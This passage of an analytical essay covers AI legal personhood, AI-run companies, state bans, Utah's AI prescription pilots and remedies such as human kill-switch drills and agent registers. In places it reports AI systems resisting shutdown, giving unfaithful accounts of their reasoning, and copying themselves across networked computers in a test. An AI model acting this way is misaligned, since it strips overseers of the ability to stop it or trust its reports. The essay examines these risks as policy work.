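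This fits non-personhood well, because the owner keeps her property, her liability and the off switch. But it depends on training, and Salib and Goldstein's model begins with an AI whose training has failed. Much of the harm AI agents could do would come from obeying people, though, and imperfect training could still prevent some of it. An agent that refused to move stolen money would be a better safeguard than Er Beng Hwa, the nominee director who knew nothing about his companies.

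In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) respond to the objection that legal duties alone could be enough. They argue, among other things, that rights could counterbalance the concentration of corporate power over AI. This argument is less convincing because companies also train the AI systems. A company whose training shaped how a million AI systems used their rights might gain power if those rights were granted.

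### Would people lose the off switch?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio firmly opposes legal rights for AI, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Dark Side of AI Rights* (2026). One good reason to be wary is that legal rights could make an AI harder to shut down. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts with an AI would mean little if people could destroy it at will, so they would let the AI sue over intentional harm. That would limit the owner's power to withdraw permission, which is the last step in the argument for non-personhood.

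*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that this conflict arises only if an AI has the kind of rights humans have, and does not arise with an AI-run company, which the state can dissolve. This is correct about the company but not about the software that runs it. A lawmaker could keep both powers by making the company a person and leaving the AI as property that its owner may switch off. But the AI would again have a reason to resist being switched off, which was the problem Salib and Goldstein set out to solve.

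Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, cites Hoel and Aguirre's working paper, *The Rights Monster*, for the claim that the stronger kind of personhood, which gives AI the rights of natural persons, would rapidly lead to human disempowerment. Hoel describes one way this could happen. If an AI or its developers believed that it was conscious, either might conclude that its welfare mattered more than human welfare. The AI could then harm people by correctly following a moral theory, without any fault in its training. Hoel would avoid this by designing AI systems that are unlikely to be conscious and have good reason to believe that they are not.

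This is a serious argument against rights based on consciousness, but Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not depend on consciousness. Even an AI that was certainly not conscious could resist being switched off, because it could not pursue its goals while off. Hoel accepts that some alignment and safety problems would remain.

The more relevant worry is that limited rights will grow into full ones. Brakel distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies from a "thick" version that includes the vote and free speech, and notes that UFAIR, a group that campaigns for AI rights, is not asking for the thin version. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests eventually giving AI agents many of the rights of human adults, including ownership of themselves. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights in their article on safety, but they also wrote *AI Suffrage for Human Flourishing*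 with Guha Krishnamurthi.

The safety article replies that foreign residents have secure contract and property rights in many countries where they cannot vote. American companies are a less reassuring precedent, because they began with commercial rights and later won constitutional protection for political spending.

### Many small companies and one shared defect

Even thin personhood can leave losses unpaid. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank models this problem in a working paper (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Companies run by AI cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and put very little money in each.

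Suppose the law requires $10,000 of capital for each delivery robot, and a robot could cause a $1,000,000 injury. An owner with 100 robots can organise them in several ways:

| Arrangement | Total capital | Available to the first victim |
|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 robots | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 20 companies with 5 robots each | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 companies with 1 robot each | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

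The owner meets the capital rule every time, but splitting the business can mean that the first victim recovers as little as 1% of the loss. Putting five robots in each company hardly increases that share. In the earlier model of care, a company with only $10,000 at stake spent nothing on precautions.

Zucca would add up liability across the companies under common control, so the victim could reach the whole $1,000,000. A-corps might make this easier because the register would show who owned each one, but an owner could still use nominees to hide the connection.

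The other effect comes from using the same AI model everywhere. Suppose 1,000 AI-run companies share a $2 million insurance fund, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, there will be about ten claims a year on average. The fund can pay for 20, which will be enough in more than 99% of years.

Now suppose the accidents all come from one defect in the model, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year and makes every company fail at once. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a single $100 million loss, and the fund can pay only 2% of it. Only the developer can fix the defect, and Zucca argues that developers currently bear just a small part of the harm their defects cause.

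Financial rules generally require firms that bundle loans and sell them to investors to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that they have a reason to check the loans. Under a similar rule, a developer that had to pay 5% of the $98 million left over would owe $4.9 million. Zucca concludes that for the developer to take efficient care, it would have to bear nearly all of the $98 million, or the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

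Ordinary solvency rules might not require a fund to hold any capital against the shared defect. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the defect had a 0.4% chance of appearing each year and were the only risk, there would be no loss in 99.6% of years, so a fund with no money would pass. The expected harm would still be $400,000 a year, but the capital rule would not reward a developer for removing the defect, even if that cost only $100,000 a year.

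Zucca does not rule out limited liability for AI entities, but would make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold enough capital to pay. A state could impose the same rules while AI remained property.

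## Will bans on AI personhood and rules requiring a human last?

A state can declare that AI is not a person and still let AI do work that the law used to reserve for humans. Utah banned AI personhood in 2024, and in 2026 it began letting AI systems renew some prescriptions and then issue new ones. The ban may well outlast rules that require a human, because those rules cost money every time they apply, while keeping the ban costs almost nobody money.

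### Who wants to keep the bans

Most American voters want AI to remain a tool under human control, according to the June 2026 poll that Brakel cites. Opinion is less firm when the question assumes that the AI can feel. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% also supported a ban on sentient AI, which suggests that many would rather not have such systems at all.

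The later bans had support from both parties, and opponents of AI personhood include groups that agree on little else. John Ehrett, writing for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, argues that Americans traditionally based rights such as free speech on human nature as God created it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) also fears that personhood would make relationships with AI more respectable and so reduce family formation. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, also opposes AI personhood, but argues that the rich already use corporate personhood to escape accountability.

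Labour unions have focused on jobs. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, backed two California bills that would have required a human in heavy self-driving trucks. Legislators passed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

### Repeal, courts and concern for AI welfare

An ordinary majority could repeal any of the four bans, but hardly anyone is asking for that, not even the industry groups that oppose the new bills in Ohio and Missouri.

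Ehrett nevertheless thinks some jurisdictions will probably recognise legal rights for AI in time. American judges gradually gave companies constitutional rights, and lawyers could argue for AI by analogy. They could also borrow arguments from animal rights cases. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to treat two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as persons and free them. It lost, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, though one judge on the state's highest court called their treatment "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy". Ehrett expects AI's supporters to have far more money than the chimpanzees' lawyers had. The objection about legal duties would also be weaker against AI, which can follow instructions and keep accounts.

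AI developers may have a financial reason to support bans on AI personhood, because granting their models legal rights might limit their freedom to retrain, copy or delete those models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has studied the welfare of its models since 2025, but no large developer appears to be asking for legal personhood for its models.

A state ban also cannot stop a federal court from applying the US Constitution. When parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI over their son's suicide, the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In May 2025 the judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Even if the company had won this argument, the right would have belonged to the company or its users, and the chatbot would not have become a legal person.

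In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Many technologists objected, and Ehrett reports that the idea has not reappeared in later resolutions.

### Could the federal government override the states?

Congress can override state law by statute, which is called pre-emption, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

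President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not address personhood, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should* points out. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats state laws like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation.

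Federal pressure may affect state statutes even though a president cannot repeal them. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that mainly requires notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The main proposals in Congress to pre-empt state laws have become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praised the draft's safety framework but judged the draft harmful overall because its pre-emption was so sweeping. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state obligations on AI developers only in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits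 and incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). States could keep their generally applicable laws and their rules on how people use AI.

A Tennessee definition of "person" would almost certainly survive the FRONTIER Act. A rule requiring a human doctor or driver probably would too, because it concerns how people use AI. In November, Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Democrats will then control the House, so broad pre-emption looks less likely than it did in June.

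### What New Jersey did to other states' company law

States can also weaken each other's rules through charter competition, in which they compete for company registrations. In the 1880s American states generally did not let one company own shares in another without special permission. Sugar refiners and oil companies avoided this restriction by forming trusts, in which the owners of competing companies handed their shares to one group of trustees. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of a company that had joined the sugar trust.

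New Jersey gave these businesses an alternative. In 1888 it began to let its companies own shares in other companies, and in 1896 it put this and other permissions into a new general company law. The sugar trust reorganised as a New Jersey company in January 1891 and carried on refining. Standard Oil made a New Jersey company its parent in 1899. Other states' limits lost much of their force because a business could choose New Jersey's law and still trade everywhere else.

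New Jersey earned so much from company fees and taxes that other states loosened their laws to compete. When New Jersey tightened its own laws in 1913, at the urging of Governor Woodrow Wilson, businesses turned to Delaware, which had copied much of New Jersey's earlier law in 1899. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years but never regained its lead.

Federal law was harder to avoid. In 1904 the US Supreme Court used the Sherman Antitrust Act to break up Northern Securities, a New Jersey company that controlled competing railways.

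If Delaware allows companies with AI managers, other states will normally recognise them, since the company, not the AI, is the legal person. Competition between states for incorporations could therefore spread AI-run companies even if no state repeals its ban on AI personhood. A state that made the AI itself a person would have less influence elsewhere, because Utah forbids its courts to recognise AI personhood and the rule that lets a company choose its home state's law covers only the company's internal affairs.

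The sugar refiners also wanted something they could not get at home. A founder who wants an AI to run her business can already use an ordinary company and a nominee director, so she has less reason to pay for a special charter. But moving is much easier than it was in 1891, because software can prepare the papers in minutes and a founder can choose among countries as well as states. Argentina's decision in August to require a responsible person after all suggests criticism can slow this competition, even where the president wants to lead it.

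### How the driver disappeared from traffic law

Legislators can remove a requirement for a human without discussing personhood, as laws on self-driving cars show. Florida's 2012 law, reproduced in Justia's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), allowed people with a valid driving licence to operate these cars. It treated the person who switched the system on as the operator, even if that person was not in the car.

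Florida stopped requiring a licensed human to operate a fully autonomous car in 2019. Under the current text in Public.Law's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, the driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator". Florida Senate's *Exemption* (2023) adds that the state's chapter on driving licences does not apply when such a car drives without a human operator.

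In 2017 the Texas Legislature made the owner of an automated driving system its operator, but only for traffic law. The same act treated the system as "licensed" and dropped the need for a licensed human, according to FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*. A 2025 act made the system itself the operator, but software cannot own money to pay a fine, so police must send any traffic citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company that the state has authorised to run it.

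| Year | State | Legal operator | Licensed human required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Florida | The person who switches the system on | Yes |
| 2017 | Texas | The system's owner, for traffic law only | No |
| 2019 | Florida | The driving system | No |
| 2025 | Texas | The driving system, with citations sent to the owner or authorised company | No |

None of these laws made a car a legal person. "Operator" is a role in traffic law, and a legislature can give that role to a machine that still cannot own property or be sued.

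Texas has meanwhile become stricter with companies that run driverless vehicles. Since May 28, 2026, they have needed state authorisation to operate commercially, according to the law firm Reyes Law. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what applicants must certify, including that the vehicle is insured and can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its driving system fails.

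Attempts to put a human back in driverless vehicles have mostly failed. A bill filed in the Florida Senate in 2024 would have required a licensed human on board any driverless vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more that carried goods or passengers on public roads. Florida's 2025 statutes contain no such requirement. Governor Newsom's vetoes blocked the requirement in California, even though a majority of legislators supported it.

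### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah is lifting the requirement that a human issue prescriptions in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together suspend particular state rules for a company for 12 months at a time. In January 2026 the health technology company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions. In October the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The pilot covers only adults and treatments applied to the skin, and runs until October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

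| Company and task | A doctor approves beforehand | A doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | At least the first 250 in each drug group | Soon after each renewal | Random sample |
| Legion Health, renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |

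A company must meet safety targets before it can move to a stage with lighter oversight. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must agree with the reviewing doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. The tests are much less likely to catch rare mistakes. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 requests, there is a slightly better than even chance that the doctors will see none in all 1,250 cases.

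Agreement is also a poor measure if the doctors tend to accept whatever the AI recommends, as many radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. Careless review would then make the AI look reliable and help justify ending review.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

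The state later tightened one requirement. Doctronic used to need 250 prescriptions in total before doctors could stop approving renewals in advance, and now needs 250 in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. A severe adverse event in any of the pilots that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla's, returns that pilot to full review by doctors.

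Utah has not loosened its rules on who is responsible for a prescription. Each one is still issued under a human doctor's licence, the company must carry insurance or set aside its own funds for malpractice, and patients keep their right to sue. In the later stages, however, the doctor may never see a prescription issued in her name. This makes her uncomfortably close to a nominee, although she helps set the AI's instructions and the state audits the results, which nobody did for Er Beng Hwa's companies in Singapore.

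### Which rules give way first

In both examples, the requirement that a human make or approve each decision was dropped first. Its cost rises with every journey or prescription, and a company can collect evidence that its system works without the human. Requirements that somebody hold the licence, carry the insurance or pay the fine have lasted much better, and Texas has added to them. A bare declaration that AI is not a person should last longest, because no business would save money if it were repealed.

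A rule requiring a human can also last because it is cheap to follow. For example, a rule that every company must have a human director might last for decades because nominee directors cost so little.

The case for automation is easier to make for driving and routine prescriptions, because crashes and disagreements with doctors are easy to count. Legislators have been firmer about requiring a human where success is harder to measure. In August 2025 Illinois barred anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Running a company is more like driving than therapy in this respect, because profits are easy to count even when the harm a company does to others is not.

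## Can the workarounds be closed?

No single remedy stops all the workarounds, because they depend on different gaps in the law. Requiring every company to have a human director does little good while a nominee will take the job for S$50 a year. Legislators could tighten such rules or regulate the AI system itself, its money and the computers it runs on.

### Requiring a human owner

The company with no members is the easiest workaround to close on paper. A legislature could require every LLC to have at least one human owner, directly or through other companies, and dissolve any LLC that went 90 days without one. The law must prevent operating agreements from changing this deadline, because Bayern's method treats it as a default rule. It must also require ownership to be traced through any chain of companies to a human, or two LLCs could still own each other.

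A company with no human owner has nobody inside it who would complain, so someone outside it must be able to enforce the rule. Wyoming lets any interested party ask a court to enforce its rule on human control of DAO LLCs, and a general statute could copy that. A company registry could handle much of the routine enforcement by asking for a human owner's name in each annual report and striking off companies that left it blank. Charities and state-owned companies would need an exception, perhaps one that requires a human board instead.

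Bayern doubts that a line of this kind would mean much, because one cooperating human is enough to authorise the software anyway, and a company with thousands of members who can act only unanimously is hardly different from a company with none. This is a good objection to counting members, but a legislature could instead ask whether an identified human, or a human board, has the practical power to replace the software, a test that a company with 1,000 powerless members would fail.

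### Can one state do it alone?

Bayern wrote in an early article, which LoPucki quotes, that legislatures could "easily amend" their LLC acts if they disliked ownerless companies. By 2019 Bayern thought that only a "fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent such companies, because a company formed in one permissive state can operate in other states.

LoPucki agrees with the later view because governments compete to sell company charters. They are reluctant to restrict a product they sell, and most founders turned away by one state would charter their AI-controlled company in another.

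A state could refuse to recognise outside companies that have no human owner. American states may exclude outside companies from local business, though not in ways that interfere with interstate commerce. California, Japan and India already apply some of their own company law to businesses that are foreign mainly on paper. Several European countries follow the "real seat" doctrine, which requires a business to incorporate where its administrative centre is and treats it as unincorporated if it doesn't.

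LoPucki expects little from these rules. California's rule governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers, which hardly matter if all of these people are nominees following software. Treaties exempt many foreign companies from the real seat doctrine. A company can also change its home by merging into a new company elsewhere or selling its assets to one, without moving any staff or equipment. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States, and only China and Japan allowed no such move in either direction.

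These are convincing reasons to doubt the existing rules, which nobody wrote with AI in mind. They are weaker against a new rule that covered every company doing business in a place, wherever it was formed. A founder can form a company anywhere, but a furniture company needs customers, a bank and a warehouse in particular places. A large market such as California or the EU could require a human owner for any company that sells, banks or keeps a warehouse there, even if the company moves its registration elsewhere.

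Congress could also set one rule for the whole country, and the limits on state interference with interstate commerce would not apply to it. Its record on company ownership is mixed. In 2016 the website GovTrack gave a bill requiring companies to report their real owners a 1% chance of passing, and LoPucki did not think the reform was viable. Congress passed a version of it in January 2021, but the Treasury has since undone most of it. LoPucki was too pessimistic about the reform passing, but had good reason to doubt that it would last.

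### A human who can switch it off

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems. They would also require AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Hoel explains part of the reasoning in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026). Companies have accumulated many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that runs a company can in effect use all of them. Hoel would reserve these rights for humans and the organisations they form, which could still use AI.

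The rule would have to define "control", or a nominee could claim to have it. One version of the rule would require every AI system that makes contracts or payments to have a named human who can stop it and freeze its money without anyone else's consent. A DAO would then need someone who could pause its programs, which would rule out the unchangeable software that Wyoming allows nonprofit DAOs to adopt.

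A regulator could test this power with an unannounced drill, in which an inspector asks the named human to halt the AI and then checks whether payments stop within the hour. A drill is harder to fake than board minutes. It would have exposed Er Beng Hwa immediately at the company where only the foreign director could sign for the bank accounts. It would also catch an AI that holds the only key to its own wallet.

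A nominee could still pass the drill and never use the power again. Regulators could limit how many companies one person may serve, so that nobody could serve 186, as Er did. They could also require a company that dismissed its named human to report why. British law already requires the departing auditor of a listed company to give written reasons. A reporting rule would discourage owners from replacing anyone who refused to approve a payment, but it wouldn't make a nominee willing to stop a system that provided her income.

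### Decisions that a court can read

A judge can fairly easily read a record of what an AI did, such as what it ordered, when and on whose account, but establishing why is much harder. A language model can write out its reasons, but those may not be what produced the decision. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may be more reliable, but a court would need evidence of that before trusting an AI's stated reasons.

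A rule on readable decisions would therefore work best if it required records of the AI's actions, its instructions and any human approvals. If a company failed to produce them, a judge could presume the disputed facts in the claimant's favour. The EU's new product liability directive similarly has courts presume a product defective if the defendant does not disclose relevant evidence as ordered. Such a presumption removes the advantage of running a system that nobody can examine. It also helps against nominees who approve decisions too quickly to have read them, but it doesn't help a claimant who has nobody to sue.

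### Money set aside for victims

Compulsory insurance could make a company careful even if it had no owner. In the earlier model of care, a company with $5,000 spent nothing on preventing a $1,000,000 loss, and the chance of harm was 10%. Suppose the law now requires it to insure the full loss, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects:

| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Premium | Total cost |
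|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $9,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $19,000 |

The company now has good reason to spend the $9,000, although no court could collect $1,000,000 from it. If it couldn't afford $19,000, it could not lawfully operate. But this works only if the insurer can observe the care. If the insurer charged every company the same premium, the company would save the $9,000 and leave the insurer with the risk.

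Licensing agencies could demand proof of insurance, as they do for driverless vehicles in Texas. Banks and large customers could demand it too. A minimum capital rule is simpler to enforce but provides less protection, because it covers losses only up to the minimum. Either requirement should apply to all companies under common control as a group, or owners will split their businesses as in Zucca's model. Insurers may refuse to cover a defect that could make thousands of AI-run companies fail at once.

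Victims would receive compensation under these rules despite almost any of the workarounds, as long as the AI operates through a business the authorities can find. The rules would not bring humans back into the decisions, because an insurer will ask for automatic monitoring if it prevents more accidents than a human reviewer.

### A register of AI agents

Another approach is to bar an AI from operating until someone has accepted responsibility for it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars by requiring an authorised entity to answer for how each car drives. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, but it can be a company, and the Act does not require a human to supervise each journey.

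British work on AI in general is at a much earlier stage. *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission of England and Wales, is a discussion paper and proposes no reforms, as Whittaker notes in *Should AI be given legal personality?* PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* highlights its warning that in some cases no human or company may be liable for what an AI does. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission did not think any AI system was clearly advanced enough for legal personality, but expected lawmakers to consider the option increasingly.

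In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed design for a register that links each AI agent to an identified legal person. One document records who created the agent and under what authority, and another sets limits on what it may do. The agent shows a digital credential to whoever it deals with, and software checks each action against the limits before the action takes effect. The public could search the register by agent but not by owner's name, which the registrar would keep.

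Suppose the furniture shopkeeper registers her agent with a limit of $20,000. If the agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 500, the price is $200,000 and the software blocks the order or refers it to her. If the agent delegates work to other agents, none can have a higher limit than the agent that delegated to it. Cancelling her agent's authority also ends the authority of every agent below it.

An agent with no identifiable owner could not register under this design, and an agent cut off from its owner would lose its credentials. The registrar would have to find out when an owner died or dissolved, so it should receive notices from the registers of deaths and companies. If sellers, banks and computing providers dealt only with registered agents, an ownerless agent could not lawfully buy what it needs.

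The design has a serious gap because the responsible legal person can be a company. An LLC without members could apparently register the AI that runs it. Hoel and Aguirre's requirement of human control would close this gap if each entry also had to name the human with the power to stop the agent.

An unregistered AI can also pretend to be human. A car without a number plate is easy to spot, but a seller who receives an email cannot see what wrote it. Sellers would have to ask all their customers to prove they were either human or registered agents, and everyone would lose some privacy.

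A register also would not stop an AI that steals what it needs. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the test measured copying more than hacking. Blycha and colleagues accept that their register could not prevent such break-ins. It could only make the copies less useful, because they would have no valid credentials to trade with. They also expect the benefit to grow as a larger share of agents is registered, which is a reason to start before unregistered agents are common.

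Governments have taken only small steps. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk systems and their providers, but the database leaves out most AI agents, and registration involves no later check on what a system does. Malay Mail (2026) reports that Singapore is building a register to track the ownership and activity of AI agents used by about 150,000 public officers. Singapore is also considering whether it needs a national register, according to a Straits Times report that Blycha and colleagues cite. A register for officials is much easier to enforce than a national one, because an employer can ban unregistered agents from its systems.

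The legal scholar Kevin Werbach would rely more on incentives. As Blycha and colleagues describe the proposal, people who register their agents would gain some legal protection, and the highest of three levels would require a bond to pay for harm. Honest businesses might register without much compulsion, but someone who built an agent for fraud would have no use for the protection.

### Banks, exchanges and computing providers

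Rules for companies and registered agents do not cover an AI that has a wallet but no company. Banks, exchanges and computing providers can still restrict such an AI by refusing it service. Governments already require banks and many exchanges to identify their customers, and could also require them to find out whether an AI runs an account and, if so, which human can stop it.

Existing checks are not always thorough. LoPucki describes a test in which J.C. Sharman, one of the researchers behind the emails to company-formation firms, set up a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. One of the five largest American banks then let the corporation open an account online after asking only for a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address. The bank did learn his real name, which would have helped the police more than a nominee's name if he had been a criminal.

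Computing providers are better placed to stop an AI whose owner has died. A provider could require someone to confirm every year that they are still responsible for a server, and suspend the server if nobody replied. The shopkeeper's agent, with its $200,000 wallet, would then stop within about a year of the shopkeeper's death unless an heir took over or the agent persuaded someone else to take responsibility for it. The check would cost very little, and legitimate customers would hardly notice it.

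In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers only, so an American shell company would have avoided the checks. An AI could also avoid them by moving to a country without such checks or to computers in people's homes. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers expected that by the end of 2026, models small enough to run on internet-connected devices would be able to copy themselves. Identity checks will therefore become less effective as small models improve, though the most capable systems still need large data centres, whose operators governments can find.

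### The precedent of company ownership rules

LoPucki thinks four changes are needed: direct regulation of the most advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and real-time tracing of international payments. The last requires cooperation between countries, and the others would work much better with it.

The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its members have agreed that each country's authorities should be able to get accurate and timely information about who owns and controls companies. FATF cannot fine anyone. Instead, assessors visit each country and publish a report, and FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces a country's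 capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

This pressure has changed laws more than practice. FATF reported in 2022 that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were effective at preventing the misuse of companies. Findley and colleagues also found no improvement over time in their email experiments. Tax havens did better than rich countries in those experiments, perhaps because they feared being listed.

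FATF has had less success with the United States, which LoPucki calls the largest supplier of anonymous companies. FATF's 2016 report found "serious gaps" in American law on the misuse of companies. FATF has never put the United States on its grey list, and the country has now undone much of its main reform. That is a bad sign for an agreement on AI-run companies, because Delaware is one of the places most likely to offer them.

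FATF's standards could still be a useful starting point. FATF members could add a requirement that every company run by AI name a human with the power to stop it, and assessors could run drills to test a sample of those people. Banks could then treat companies from countries without the rule as high-risk customers. An agreement would need only enough countries to make it hard for an AI-run company from outside to find a bank or customers.

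The table shows what each remedy could do if governments enforced it reasonably well.

| Workaround | Human owner required | Outside companies refused | Human who can stop the AI | Capital or insurance | Register of agents | Checks by banks, exchanges and computing providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members, or two that own each other | Stops it in that state | Stops it from trading locally | Stops it | Pays victims | Stops it only if entries must name a human | Help if they trace real owners |
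| Unregistered DAO | No effect | Little effect | Helps if someone can pause its programs | Hard to impose | Limits its AI agents | Limit its access to ordinary money |
| Nominee director or owner | No effect | No effect | Exposes nominees with no power | Pays victims | Little effect | Little effect |
| AI with its own wallet | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the human can freeze the money | Little effect without a company | Keeps it from sellers who check | Stop it if its provider can find it |
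| Agent whose owner has died | No effect | No effect | Needs a named successor | A bond could pay victims | Cancels its credentials | Stop it at the next annual check |
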